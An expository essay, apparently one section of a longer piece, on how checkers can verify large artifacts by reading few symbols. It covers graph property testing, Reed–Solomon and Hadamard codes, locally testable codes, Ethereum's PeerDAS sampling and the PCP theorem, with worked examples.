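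If the checker has at most k centres and fewer than a fraction ε of the points lie more than d from all of them, then nearly all the points fit into k clusters of diameter 2d. So if the data is far from fitting even these larger clusters, at least a fraction ε of the points are always uncovered, and the checker can find them by sampling. For ten clusters, with ε at 1% and a 5% chance of a miss, about 5,300 points are enough for a dataset of any size. This adds a second kind of slack, because data that fits clusters of diameter 2d but not d may be accepted or rejected.

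### Graphs

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. For example, the vertices could be the claims in a report, with an edge between any two that contradict each other. A graph is *bipartite* if its vertices can be split into two groups with no edge inside either group. If the graph of claims is bipartite, the claims can be split into two groups so that no two claims in the same group contradict each other.

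In the standard model for dense graphs, the tester can query whether any two vertices are joined. A graph is ε-far from bipartite if at least εn² edges must be removed to make it bipartite. For 10,000 vertices and an ε of 1%, that is a million edges out of about 50 million possible. The tester draws a random set of vertices, queries every pair among them, and accepts if the subgraph they form is bipartite. It never rejects a bipartite graph, because every subgraph of a bipartite graph is also bipartite.

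The proof that it catches the others divides the sample into two batches. Splitting the first batch into two sides determines where most of the remaining vertices must go, because a vertex joined to one on the left must go on the right, and vice versa. A large enough first batch has edges to almost every vertex with many neighbours, and the other vertices have too few edges to matter. If the graph is ε-far from bipartite, every split leaves many edges inside one side or the other, and random pairs from the second batch will probably include one. The number of possible splits of the first batch depends only on ε, so a sufficiently large second batch can rule out all of them.

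The sample size therefore depends on ε and not on n. Rubinfeld and Shapira give the original requirement as on the order of 1/ε³ vertices, and *Polynomial Property Testing* (Gishboliner and Shapira, 2025) reports a later bound close to 1/ε. At an ε of 1%, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, this reduces the sample from a million vertices to a hundred. The same method can test whether three groups are enough, although deciding this exactly is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it.

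In *A Combinatorial Characterization of the Testable Graph Properties*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues worked out which properties of dense graphs a checker can test with a number of queries that depends only on ε. They used Szemerédi's regularity lemma, by which the vertices of any large graph can be divided into a bounded number of groups so that the edges between most pairs of groups look random. The density of edges between each pair of groups roughly summarizes the graph. Roughly speaking, a property is testable if and only if a limited set of such summaries determines whether a graph is close to having it. *A characterization of testable hypergraph properties* (2017) extends the result to structures whose edges join more than two vertices.

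Testable properties include every property that a graph keeps when vertices are removed, such as being bipartite or containing no triangle (three vertices all joined to one another). The tester is again simple, since it only looks at a random sample of the graph.

### Astronomical constants

Even when the number of queries doesn't depend on n, it may still be far too large to use. To test for triangles, a checker can draw random sets of three vertices and reject if any set forms a triangle. This works because a graph that is ε-far from triangle-free must contain at least δn³ triangles, where δ depends only on ε. But δ may be extremely small, so the checker may need a very large number of draws to find a triangle.

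The best general upper bound on 1/δ is a tower of twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is proportional to log(1/ε). A tower of height four is 65,536, and one of height five is a number with 19,729 digits.

The true value may be much smaller. The best known lower bound has the form exp(C·log²(1/ε)), which grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε but far more slowly than a tower. *An improved construction for the triangle removal lemma* (2025) doubled the constant C, which barely narrowed the gap between the bounds. *Minimum-degree thresholds beyond bounded colourability* (2026) still gives a tower-type upper bound for the general problem, but it also reports that 1/δ grows only in proportion to 1/ε if every vertex has enough neighbours.

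These bounds matter only when the test accepts. If the checker finds a triangle, the graph is not triangle-free. But if it draws a million sets of vertices and finds none, no general theorem provides a useful guarantee that the graph is within 1% of triangle-free.

### Sparse graphs

In most reports, few claims contradict each other, so the graph of contradictions is sparse. If each of 10,000 claims contradicts at most 50 others, the graph has at most 250,000 edges. Deleting all of them changes fewer than 1% of the n² pairs, so the dense-graph tester could accept every such graph without checking any pairs.

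For sparse graphs, researchers instead let the checker ask for a vertex's neighbours, and they measure distance as a fraction of the most edges the graph could have, given a fixed limit on neighbours per vertex. Testing then becomes harder. Rubinfeld and Shapira report that the number of queries needed to test whether a graph is bipartite grows roughly as the square root of n, and that testing whether the vertices can be split into three groups with no edges inside a group requires a number proportional to n. Bipartiteness is hard to test because a sparse graph may contain no short cycles, so that every small neighbourhood is a tree and therefore bipartite, while the whole graph is far from bipartite. A constant number of queries is still enough to test whether a sparse graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing edges.

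### Simple rules, expensive tests

A property can be hard to test from a few places even when it consists of simple local rules. Suppose a column keeps a running total of 10,000 fixed numbers, and someone makes an addition error in line 5,000. Every total from there on is wrong, about half the column, yet every line except that one follows correctly from the line before. A checker that repeats a few random additions will probably miss the error.

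Ben-Sasson, Harsha and Raskhodnikova (2005), in *Some 3CNF Properties Are Hard to Test*, considered strings of n bits that have to satisfy a fixed list of rules known to the checker, where each rule concerns at most three bits. They proved that for some lists the checker has to read a constant fraction of the string, even if the string is far from satisfying all the rules. This is true even though the bits a rule concerns, three at most, are enough to prove that the string breaks it. When each rule concerns only two bits, about √n queries are always enough.

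Their construction begins with rules of the form "these few bits must contain an even number of ones", with the bits for each rule chosen at random. They showed that a string can break just one of these rules and still be far from any string that obeys them all. Flipping a bit to fix the broken rule also breaks other rules that involve that bit, and fixing those breaks still more. The checker then has to find one broken rule among a number of rules proportional to n. Adding many rules together to check them at once would save very little reading, because the combined rule would involve so many bits.

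Ben-Sasson and colleagues also describe a property, suggested by Madhu Sudan, for which small pieces of evidence of a violation don't even exist. The artifact lists a polynomial's values at n points, and the polynomial's degree must be at most n/2. Any n/2 values fit some such polynomial, so a checker that reads half the list can't detect a violation.

An object that is far from having a testable property must break many local rules. Rubinfeld and Shapira call a set of local rules *robust* if any object that obeys most of them is close to one that obeys them all. The rules behind the binary-search test and the standard test for linear functions are robust, but the rules requiring each entry to be smaller than the next are not.

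### What counts as far

How much a tester's guarantee means depends on how distance is measured. Ergün and colleagues give the example of testing whether a graph is *not* bipartite. Adding a triangle, which takes at most three new edges, makes any graph non-bipartite. Every large graph is therefore close to a non-bipartite one, so a program that accepts every large graph without reading it meets the definition of a tester.

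Similarly, Blais and Rubinfeld note that a shape can gain any amount of surface area through changes that take up no volume. So if distance is measured by volume, testing whether a shape has *at least* a certain surface area would be trivial. Testing whether it has *at most* a certain area is still useful, because the test doesn't have to detect the thin spikes that could spoil an exact measurement.

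Ergün and colleagues choose the distance to suit the task. For a program that answers yes or no about its input, they treat any two cases with different answers as infinitely far apart. The checker can then accept a wrong "yes" only if the input is close to one for which "yes" would be right. For sorting programs, they measure distance by counting insertions and deletions. If a program leaves out the smallest number and adds a wrong one at the end, every position holds the wrong number, but two edits turn the output into the correct list.

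Testing for rare cases requires a different measure of distance. By the usual measure, a function that flags one input in a million is almost identical to one that never flags anything, so a tester with ε at 1% can't distinguish them. Some recent work measures disagreement relative to the number of inputs the function flags, and gives the tester random examples of flagged inputs. This makes the test meaningful, but the tester sometimes has to examine many more inputs. *Halfspaces are hard to test with relative error* (2025) proves a lower bound on how many it must examine under this measure for functions that compare a weighted sum with a threshold.

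Weighting the claims in a report, as in a weighted spot-check, also means choosing how to measure its distance from correct. If the conclusion is the only false claim in a report of 10,000 claims, the report is 0.01% from correct when all claims count equally, but 50% from correct when the conclusion carries half the weight.

### Neural networks

*Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) applies property testing to small neural networks. The basic network has n binary inputs, a layer of m hidden nodes, and one output. Each hidden node computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces negative results with zero. The network outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the hidden nodes is positive, and 0 otherwise. The checker queries individual weights instead of running the network.

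A network is (ε, δ)-far from computing a function if it still disagrees with the function on more than a fraction δ of the inputs after any change to at most a fraction ε of the weights in each layer. Czumaj and Sohler's main example is the function that outputs 0 on every input. Deciding exactly whether a network computes this function is NP-hard. Their tester picks random input nodes and hidden nodes, reads only the weights between them and the weights from those hidden nodes to the output, and checks whether this small network, with its threshold suitably adjusted, ever outputs 1.

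The number of queries is on the order of ln²(1/(ελ))/ε⁶, where λ is the allowed chance of error, and does not depend on the size of the network. With λ at 5% and the constant factor left out, this is about 28 million queries at an ε of 10% and 58 trillion at 1%. For a network with ℓ hidden layers, the main factor is (1/ε)^(8ℓ), which is 10^16 for two layers at an ε of 10%. This is a theoretical result about what a small part of a network reveals, and is far from a practical way to inspect large models.

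Reading a network's weights can reveal something that running the network would miss. Czumaj and Sohler construct networks that their tester recognises as far from the zero function, although a checker trying random inputs would have to try a number exponential in n before the network output a 1. This advantage depends on measuring disagreement over uniformly random inputs. They prove that if the inputs come from an unknown distribution, even testing for the zero function takes a number of queries almost proportional to n.

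The choice of distance also limits what an acceptance means. Suppose only one of a network's many hidden nodes affects the output, and that node makes the network output 1 on every input except all zeros. Setting the node's output weight to zero is a tiny change, but it makes the network always output 0. The original network is therefore close to the zero function even though it outputs 0 on only one input. More generally, Czumaj and Sohler prove that every sufficiently large network of the basic kind is close either to the zero function or to the function that outputs 1 on everything except all zeros. Both functions are *monotone*, meaning that switching an input from 0 to 1 never switches the output from 1 to 0. A test for monotonicity can therefore accept every such network without reading any weights.

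### What a tester needs

A property tester can check an artifact in its original form and needs nothing from its producer. But it must be able to go directly to any position in the artifact, which is why binary search saves no time on a tape that can only be played from beginning to end.

As with a spot-check, the producer must finish the artifact before the queries begin. Otherwise it could pass the binary-search test without ever writing a list, by answering "7" for position 7, "8" for position 8, and so on.

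The checker also needs a formal statement of the property and a sensible measure of distance from it. "In increasing order" is precise enough to test, but "well organised" isn't. Finally, whoever relies on the verdict has to tolerate small deviations, because the single-error argument still applies to a list with one misplaced entry.

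## How can a format make a small error show everywhere?

A single wrong entry in a long list is hard to find because it affects only one position. An *error-correcting code* turns each message into a longer string, its *codeword*, so that the codewords of any two different messages differ in many places, even if the messages differ in only one. Engineers have used such codes since the 1940s to repair damaged messages, and the codes now protect text messages, CDs and cloud storage. Their redundancy can also help a checker that reads only a few symbols.

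### Reed–Solomon codes

Suppose the message is 3, 5. We can draw a straight line with height 3 at position 0 and height 5 at position 1, and use its heights at positions 0 through 7 as the codeword: 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17. If the message is 3, 6, the line is steeper and the codeword is 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 24. Changing one number in the message changes seven of the eight symbols in the codeword, because two different lines cross at most once.

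A *Reed–Solomon code* does the same for longer messages, using a polynomial in place of the line. A polynomial is a sum of multiples of powers of x, such as 3 + 2x + 5x², and its degree is the highest power in it. Just as two values fix a line, 1,000 values fix a polynomial of degree at most 999. The encoder finds the polynomial that takes the message's 1,000 values at 1,000 chosen points, and writes out its values at 4,000 points. (It does the arithmetic modulo a large prime number, so the symbols don't grow.)

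Suppose someone changes one value in the message. The difference between the old and new polynomials has degree at most 999 and isn't zero everywhere, so it equals zero at no more than 999 points. The two codewords therefore agree in at most 999 positions and differ in at least 3,001.

Two offices each hold a copy of a list of 1,000 numbers and want to confirm that the copies match. If one number differs and the offices compare five random entries, they find the difference 0.5% of the time. If each office first encodes its copy as a codeword of 4,000 symbols and they compare five random symbols, they miss the difference less than once in 1,000 tries. The encoding makes it just as easy to test whether 1,000 values are all zero, because a single nonzero value makes at least 3,001 of the 4,000 symbols nonzero.

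The code also tolerates damage. Any 1,000 correct symbols are enough to reconstruct the polynomial, so the other 3,000 can go missing. If up to 1,500 symbols are wrong and nobody knows which, the original is still the closest codeword to the damaged string.

But a code only magnifies the difference between two messages. It doesn't show which one is right, because a report with a false date also has a valid codeword.

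### Testing whether a string is a codeword

Each office in the example trusted its own encoding, but an untrusted producer might supply a string that isn't a codeword, such as the first half of one codeword followed by the second half of another. Two people who decoded different parts of it would recover different messages.

With a Reed–Solomon code, a checker can't rule this out by reading a few symbols. Any 1,000 symbols fit some polynomial of degree at most 999, so the checker must read at least 1,001 to detect an error. Sudan's example has the same obstacle, since no small piece of evidence can show a violation.

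The *Hadamard code* avoids this problem. The codeword for a k-bit message has one entry for every selection of the message's bits. The entry is 1 if the selected bits contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. We can label each selection with k bits, so 110 means "the first two bits" of a three-bit message. For the message 101, the entries from 000 to 111 are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. For the message 100, they are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, which differs in four of the eight places. The codewords for any two different k-bit messages differ in exactly half their entries.

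Let f(x) be the entry for selection x, with bits added without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The codewords are exactly the *linear* functions, which satisfy f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every x and y. The test that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld devised around 1990 picks x and y at random, reads f(x), f(y) and f(x + y), and rejects the string if the equation fails.

In the codeword for 101, for example, the entries for 011 and 110 are both 1. They add up to 0, which is the entry for 011 + 110 = 101, so the test passes. If someone flips the entry for 110, 18 of the 64 possible pairs fail, including this one, so one run of the test catches the flip 28% of the time.

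Rubinfeld and Shapira give a general guarantee that if fewer than 2/9 of all pairs fail, the share of entries that must change to make the function linear is at most half the share of failing pairs. So a string that differs from every codeword in at least 1% of its entries fails on at least 2% of pairs, and 149 runs of the test (447 reads) detect it at least 95% of the time, whatever the string's length.

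The choice of equation matters because, as with the tests of order, comparing neighbours misses errors that comparing random, distant positions would catch. Over the numbers from 0 to 999,999, with sums wrapping around, the linear functions are also exactly those that satisfy f(x + 1) − f(x) = f(1) for every x. A function that repeatedly counts from 0 to 999 breaks this rule at only one position in 1,000, but 99.9% of its values would have to change to make it linear.

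### Local correction

If a string is close to a Hadamard codeword, a checker can also recover any entry of that codeword without decoding the whole string. To recover the entry at x, it picks a random y and computes f(x + y) + f(y), which equals f(x) in an undamaged codeword. This is safer than reading f(x) directly, because the string might be damaged at x, while each of the two positions the checker reads is equally likely to be anywhere in the string. If 5% of the entries are wrong, both reads are correct at least 90% of the time, and a majority vote over five independent choices of y gives the right answer more than 99% of the time.

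Rubinfeld and Shapira use the same vote to prove that the linearity test works. Let g(x) be the value that wins the vote for f(x) when every y is counted.

- Wherever f and g differ, at least half of the choices of y make the test fail. Such places are therefore rare if few pairs fail.
- Two random voters disagree only if one of two random runs of the test would fail. With fewer than 2/9 of pairs failing, this makes every vote lopsided, with more than two thirds for the winner.
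- For any x and z, some single y must therefore side with the winner in the votes on x, on z and on x + z. Adding up the three votes shows that g(x) + g(z) = g(x + z), so g is linear and f is close to it.

The drawback of the Hadamard code is its length, which is 2^k for a message of k bits. A message of 300 bits, or about 40 characters of text, would need a codeword with more symbols than there are particles in the visible universe. Quanta Magazine's *‘Magical’ Error Correction Scheme Proved Inherently Inefficient* (2024) reports a proof that the simplest codes with local correction can't be shorter. Codes that allow more reads can be shorter, and Babai and colleagues built one that turns a message of length N into a codeword of length at most N^(1+ε), for any chosen ε above zero. It recovers any bit from a string with up to 10% errors in time that grows as a power of log N, though the power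 rises as ε shrinks.

### Shortening the code

A *locally testable code* has a test that reads a fixed number of symbols and rejects every string with probability at least proportional to the string's distance from the code. In his doctoral thesis, Daniel Spielman described how a receiver could use such a code to read a few bits of a noisy signal, estimate whether decoding would succeed, and request a retransmission if it probably wouldn't. He noted that in all the examples known at the time, the ratio of message length to codeword length shrank towards zero as messages grew.

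Researchers spent three decades trying to improve length, distance and number of reads at the same time. Replacing linear functions with low-degree polynomials in several variables reduced the length from exponential to polynomial. Later codes kept the distance and the number of reads constant, but their codewords were longer than the message by a factor that grew as a power of log n. Others kept the length proportional to the message but needed more reads as the message grew. Some experts suspected that no code could combine proportional length with constant distance and a constant number of reads.

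In *Locally Testable Codes with constant rate, distance, and locality*, Dinur, Evra and colleagues (2021) built codes that keep all three constant, and Panteleev and Kalachev did so independently. Dinur and colleagues place each bit of the codeword on a square in a large network of squares. The squares that meet at a corner form a table of D rows and D columns, and in a codeword every row and column of every table belongs to a fixed small code. The test picks a random corner, reads its table and checks that every row and column belongs to the small code.

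The test works because neighbouring tables share rows or columns. The rules overlap so much that an inconsistency in one table tends to cause others nearby, and the network is so well connected that a string far from the code must fail the test at many corners. In the random codes from Ben-Sasson and colleagues' work, by contrast, a string can be far from every codeword yet break only one rule.

The test reads a constant number of bits, D², but the proof guarantees suitable small codes only when D is above a threshold that it bounds by 2^400. With these constants, the test would read more than 2^800 bits, so for any file that could exist, reading the whole file would take fewer reads.

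First and Lazarovici (2025), in *Good Locally Testable Codes with Small Alphabet and Small Query Size*, reduced the number of reads to three for strings of bits, where two are provably not enough, and to two for strings over any larger alphabet. But their method starts from a code with a huge alphabet, and its guarantees on length, distance and detection shrink by a factor that is at best polynomial in the size of that alphabet. Each run of the test is short, but the checker might need an astronomical number of runs. The 2021 construction appeared in a leading mathematics journal as *Good Locally Testable Codes* (2026), and *Asymptotically Good Quantum Locally Testable Codes* (2026) extends the result to codes for quantum information. None of these theoretical advances makes the codes practical.

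Practical systems avoid the problem by having the producer supply extra information. *Codes on any Cayley Graph have an Interactive Oracle Proof of Proximity* (2025), for example, describes a protocol in which the checker questions the producer to test whether a string is close to a codeword. The producer can also supply a *commitment*, a short value that fixes a long string so that the producer can't change it afterwards.

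### Data availability sampling in Ethereum

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record that thousands of independent computers, or nodes, maintain together. Services known as rollups process transactions elsewhere and post the data to Ethereum in large packets called blobs. If a producer published only a commitment to a blob and withheld the blob, nobody else could reconstruct the rollup's accounts. Nodes used to guard against this by downloading every blob in full.

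Since December 2025, Ethereum has used a system called PeerDAS, which Ryan, Feist and colleagues (2024) proposed in *EIP-7594*. Wagner and Zapico describe how it works in *A Documentation of Ethereum's PeerDAS*. A blob's 4,096 numbers define a polynomial of degree at most 4,095, which the encoder evaluates at 8,192 points. It divides this extended blob into 128 cells, and the cells in the same position across all blobs in a block make up a column. Each node downloads only some of the 128 columns.

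Any 64 columns are enough to rebuild every blob, so a producer who wants to hide even one number must withhold at least 65 of the 128 columns, over half of the encoded data. According to Consensys' *PeerDAS*, an ordinary node stores four columns and samples four more. Ethereum's *Fulu -- Honest Validator* requires at least eight from nodes that run validators, which vote on new blocks. If only 63 columns are available, a node that asks for eight at random receives all of them 0.27% of the time. Encoding doubles the size of the data, so eight columns, a sixteenth of the encoded data, are the size of an eighth of the original. At the target of 14 blobs per block that Consensys lists, a node downloads about 0.23 megabytes instead of 1.8.

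The 0.27% figure assumes that the producer can't predict which columns the node will request. In Ryan and colleagues' specification, a node's identifier determines which columns it stores, so a producer might fool one particular node by releasing only those columns. *Revisiting Secure DAS in One and Two Dimensions* analyses a stronger adversary, which sees all the requests before it decides what to release and which nodes to fool.

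Fooling many nodes is much harder. Nodes that together hold 64 different columns can pool them and rebuild the data, so all the fooled nodes must have drawn their columns from the same 63. Suppose 10,000 nodes each choose eight columns at random. Any given set of 63 columns would satisfy about 27 of them. Even if the producer sees every choice before picking the best set, the chance that it can satisfy 200 nodes is below 10^−60. A few samples are therefore fairly weak evidence for a single node that is being targeted, but the whole network's samples are strong evidence that the data is available.

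The samples would be much weaker evidence if the columns didn't come from real codewords. Each cell therefore comes with a short proof that it matches the commitment to its blob's polynomial. Wagner and Zapico show that, under cryptographic assumptions, everyone who reconstructs the data from the same commitments gets the same result. The proofs are slow to compute but quick to check, so Ryan and colleagues require the blob's sender to compute them.

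Ethernal, a company that makes blockchain software, reported that the system was working eight months after launch. Nodes also have to keep the columns they are responsible for storing. ethPandaOps describes a monitoring tool, dasmon, that continually requests columns that nodes report having and checks the replies against the commitments.

### Auditing files that aren't encoded

A storage company's customers could run the same kind of audit on an ordinary file, by requesting random blocks and comparing them with fingerprints they had kept. But without a code, the audit would probably miss the loss of a single block, and that block may contain the one record a customer needs.

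If the customer first encodes the file at twice its length, so that any half of the blocks can restore it, only a loss of more than half the blocks destroys data. Sampling can detect a loss that large, since ten random requests miss it less than once in 1,000 audits.

Both kinds of audit show that someone can recover the data, but not that the data is correct. A blob of random numbers, or a list of fraudulent transactions, passes every check in PeerDAS as long as the producer encodes and publishes it properly, so rollups have to establish separately that their transactions are valid.

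### Encodings that make any efficient check local

A format can also let a checker test whether a message has a particular property. Dinur, Goldreich and Gur (2018), in *Every set in P is strongly testable under a suitable encoding*, proved this for every property in P, meaning every property a computer can decide in time polynomial in the length of the input. Each one has an encoding that can be computed and reversed in polynomial time and that a checker can test with a constant number of queries. This includes properties that are extremely hard to test in their original form, such as obeying one of Ben-Sasson and colleagues' lists of three-bit rules.

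One half of the encoding is a codeword for the message, repeated many times, and the other half is a specially written proof that the message has the property. The checker reads a few symbols from each half. It always accepts a correct encoding of a message that has the property, and it rejects any other string with probability at least proportional to the string's distance from the nearest correct encoding. A list with one misplaced entry is almost sorted in its original form, but any encoding of it is far from every correct encoding of a sorted list, so the checker has a substantial chance of rejecting it.

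The theorem would be worthless if any encoding were allowed. Suppose an encoder pads a list of 1,000 entries with 999,000 copies of the number 1. The list is then only 0.1% of the string, so at an ε of 1% every padded list counts as close to sorted, and the checker can accept them all without looking at the entries. Dinur, Goldreich and Gur rule this out by requiring that messages far from having the property remain far from it after encoding. They also require all messages of the same length to have encodings of the same length. Otherwise the encoder could check the property itself and give messages that have it an odd length and the rest an even length, so the checker would only have to read the length.

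### Who does the encoding

Whoever encodes an artifact has to read all of it, because every part of the message affects the codeword. Babai and colleagues note that suitable codes take nearly linear time to compute. If the checker does the encoding, this uses up the time that checking was meant to save. It can still be worthwhile when one encoding serves many later checks, as when a customer audits a stored file every day. Otherwise the producer does the encoding, and the checker needs a codeword test or a commitment. The checker must also confirm that the codeword contains the same text that people will read, since a producer could encode a correct report and circulate a slightly different one.

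The symbols that a Reed–Solomon code adds are useless to a human reader. Each is a weighted sum of all 1,000 values in the message, so someone who reads symbol 2,317 learns nothing about any particular claim. The encoder can leave the original 1,000 values readable at the start and put the 3,000 added symbols after them. If someone then changes one date and encodes the report again, all 3,000 added symbols change, but they match the report with the new date. A person checking whether the date is true still has to find it in the readable part, where it occupies one position in 1,000.

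## How can a proof be checked by reading a few bits?

Suppose a mathematical proof has a million steps and one of them is false. A checker that examines one random step has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the error, yet that error may invalidate the whole proof. For example, a single division by zero is enough to "prove" that 1 equals 2, even if every other step is correct.

Encoding the proof isn't enough on its own, because a flawed proof has a valid codeword too. In a *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, the producer writes the proof in a format that can be checked by reading a few randomly chosen bits. If the claim is false, the checker has a substantial chance of finding an error, whatever string the producer supplies.

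### The PCP theorem

The theorem covers every question in *NP*, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. One such question is whether a graph has a 3-colouring, which gives each vertex one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The ordinary proof that a graph has one is the colouring itself, which a checker verifies by looking at every edge.

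Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem*, state the theorem for this question. There is a checker with the following properties for every graph of n vertices:

- If the graph has a 3-colouring, some proof string, of length polynomial in n, makes the checker accept with certainty.
- If it has none, the checker rejects every proof string with probability at least γ, a constant above zero.
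- The checker flips on the order of log n coins and reads a constant number of bits of the proof.

Every question in NP translates efficiently into a question about 3-colouring, so the theorem extends to all of NP. In *Probabilistic Checking of Proofs*, Arora and Safra (1998) write PCP(r, q) for the class of questions that a checker can settle in this way by flipping about r coins and reading about q bits. In their notation, the theorem is NP = PCP(log n, 1).

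The number of coin flips limits the length of the proof. A checker that flips r coins has 2^r possible runs, so if it reads q bits in each, at most q·2^r positions can matter. With r proportional to log n, this is a polynomial in n. *Verifying Membership in NP-languages, or How to Avoid Reading Long Proofs* (Reyzin, 1996) explains why much less randomness is unlikely to be enough. With so few coin flips, fewer than n positions would matter, and a computer could try every way of filling them in and so settle NP questions much faster than most researchers think possible.

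The constant γ can be small, because the checker can repeat the test on the same string with fresh coins.

The theorem reduces only how much of the *proof* the checker reads. The checker still reads the whole statement, which here is the graph, and takes polynomial time. It tests whether the graph has a 3-colouring, not whether the whole proof string is correct, so if the graph does have one, the checker may accept a string that contains mistakes.

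In 1991, Babai and colleagues showed how to check a proof by reading a power of log n bits, and Feige and others showed how to do it with about log n · log log n. Arora and Safra reduced the number to log n and then below it. In 1992, Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy proved the theorem by reducing the number to a constant.

Much of the interest came from a connection that Feige's group had found with approximation. If a claim is true, some string passes all the checker's possible tests, and if it is false, every string fails at least a share γ of them. Estimating the largest share that a string can pass, to within less than γ/2, would therefore settle the claim, so this must be about as hard as answering NP questions exactly. Arora and Safra used this kind of reasoning to show that it is NP-hard to approximate, within any constant factor, the size of the largest group of vertices in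 a graph that are all joined to each other.

### A complete example

The PCP with the simplest checks is extremely long. It proves that a system of quadratic equations has a solution when every variable is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Every question in NP translates into one of this kind too. Take the system

u₁u₂ = 0 and u₁ + u₂ = 1,

which has the solution u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0. If we change the first equation to u₁u₂ = 1, there is no solution, because both variables would have to be 1 and their sum would be 0.

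For the true claim, the producer writes two tables, both of them Hadamard codewords:

- Table f has an entry for every selection of variables, giving the sum of the selected ones. For no variables, u₁, u₂ and both, the entries are 0, 1, 0, 1.
- Table g does the same for the products u₁u₁, u₁u₂, u₂u₁ and u₂u₂, whose values are 1, 0, 0, 0. It has 16 entries, and an entry is 1 exactly when the selection includes u₁u₁.

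Since 0 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1, each variable equals its own square. The equation u₁ + u₂ = 1 is therefore the same as u₁u₁ + u₂u₂ = 1, and one entry of g shows whether it holds. Every quadratic equation corresponds to an entry of g, so if g were known to be correct, a checker could test any equation by reading one bit. Because g may be incorrect, the checker uses the three checks below.

The checker begins with the linearity test, reading three entries of each table. If either table differs from every linear function in at least 4% of its entries, that table fails the test at least 8% of the time. Otherwise, f differs in fewer than 4% of its entries from the correct table for one particular list of values, u, and g differs in fewer than 4% of its entries from the correct table for one particular list of supposed products, w.

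Next the checker tests whether w contains the products of the values in u. It picks two random selections of variables, r and s, and multiplies f(r) by f(s). Multiplying out the brackets gives the sum of all products with one factor from r and the other from s, so the result should match the entry in g for that selection of products.

We can mark the wrong products in a false w on a grid with one row and one column for each variable. Then w fails the check when an odd number of marks lie where the rows in r cross the columns in s. Some column contains a mark, and a random choice of rows includes an odd number of that column's marks half the time. When it does, a random choice of columns makes the total odd half the time. A false w therefore fails the check with probability at least 1/4.

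Suppose the producer wants to prove the false claim that u₁u₂ = 1 and u₁ + u₂ = 1 can both hold. It writes f for the values u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0, and writes g for the products u₁u₁ = 1, u₁u₂ = 1, u₂u₁ = 0 and u₂u₂ = 0, so that both equations appear to hold. If r is u₁ and s is u₂, then f gives 1 × 0 = 0 but g gives 1. They disagree whenever r includes u₁ and s includes u₂, which is 4 of the 16 possible choices. If the producer also changes u₂u₁ to 1 to match u₁u₂, f and g disagree for 6 of the 16.

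The checker must recover the required entry of g by local correction, which adds two entries at random-looking positions, rather than read it directly. A direct read is unsafe because, with ten variables, this check uses only about a million of g's 2^100 entries, and a producer could falsify all of those million or so and still pass the linearity test.

The last check covers the equations. Testing one random equation would probably miss a single false one among thousands, so the checker flips a coin for each equation and adds up the chosen ones. The total is another quadratic equation, which the checker tests with one corrected reading of g. If any equation is false, the total is false exactly half the time, because for any results of the other coins, including that equation changes whether the total is true.

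Suppose the producer of the false claim writes honest tables for u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0. Then u₁u₂ = 1 is false and u₁ + u₂ = 1 is true. The proof fails the check if the checker chooses only the first equation. It also fails if the checker chooses both, because u₁u₂ + u₁ + u₂ should then be 0 but is 1.

A false claim has no solution, so any pair of tables must have at least one of the following faults. The percentages allow for the chance that the checker reads a damaged entry.

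| Problem with the tables | Chance that one run exposes it |
|---|---|
| f or g is at least 4% from linear | at least 8% |
| The values in w are not the products of those in u | at least 25% − 16% = 9% |
| The products are right but an equation is false | at least 50% − 8% = 42% |

One run reads 12 bits. Together, 36 runs read 432 bits and expose any false claim at least 95% of the time, for any number of variables and equations. *Notes on Complexity Theory* describes the same tests and also leaves the constants unoptimized.

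However, with n variables the two tables have 2^n + 2^(n²) entries. That is 20 bits for two variables, which the checker could read in full, but more than 10^120 bits for 20 variables. The construction is still useful because the proof of the full theorem uses it as a component that handles only very small claims, as Harsha and Cotter point out in *NP ⊆ PCP [poly, O(1)]*.

### Shorter proofs from polynomials

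Codes based on low-degree polynomials are much shorter. Suppose a graph has a million vertices, which we arrange in a grid of 100 × 100 × 100. Each vertex then has three coordinates from 0 to 99, and exactly one polynomial in three variables, of degree at most 99 in each, gives every vertex its colour. The producer lists this polynomial's values at all points with coordinates from 0 to 3,000, doing arithmetic modulo the prime 3,001. The table has 27 billion entries, and two different polynomials of this kind agree on at most 10% of them. (The known tests need larger fields, which make the table longer.)

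The checker tests whether the table comes from a low-degree polynomial by looking at straight lines, because restricting such a polynomial to a line gives a low-degree polynomial in one variable. The producer adds a one-variable polynomial for each line to the proof. The checker picks a random line and a random point on it, and compares the table's value at that point with the value of the line's polynomial. If the probability δ that this test fails is small enough, the table differs from some low-degree polynomial in at most a fraction 4δ of its entries.

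The checker also has to confirm that the colouring is legal. *Ideals, Macaulay Bases, and PCPs* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2025) uses −1, 0 and 1 as the colours. A vertex's value c is one of these exactly when c(c − 1)(c + 1) is zero. For two vertices with colours c and d, the product of c − d − i over i = −2, −1, 1 and 2 is zero exactly when the colours differ. Multiplying this product by a polynomial that is 1 for pairs joined by an edge and 0 for other pairs means that only joined vertices have to differ. The colouring is therefore legal if and only if both polynomials are zero at every point of a grid.

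A colouring with one bad edge makes the second polynomial nonzero at only a couple of grid points, and sampling the grid would miss them. But consider the case of one variable, where a polynomial is zero at both 0 and 1 exactly when it is a multiple of x(x − 1). Similarly, a polynomial P in three variables is zero on the whole grid exactly when

P = Q₁·Z(x₁) + Q₂·Z(x₂) + Q₃·Z(x₃),

where Z(x) is the product x(x − 1)…(x − 99) and the Qs have suitably low degree. The producer supplies tables for the Qs, and the checker compares the two sides at a random point, usually outside the grid. The right-hand side is zero everywhere on the grid. If P isn't, the two sides are different polynomials whatever Qs the producer chose, and in a large enough field they disagree almost everywhere.

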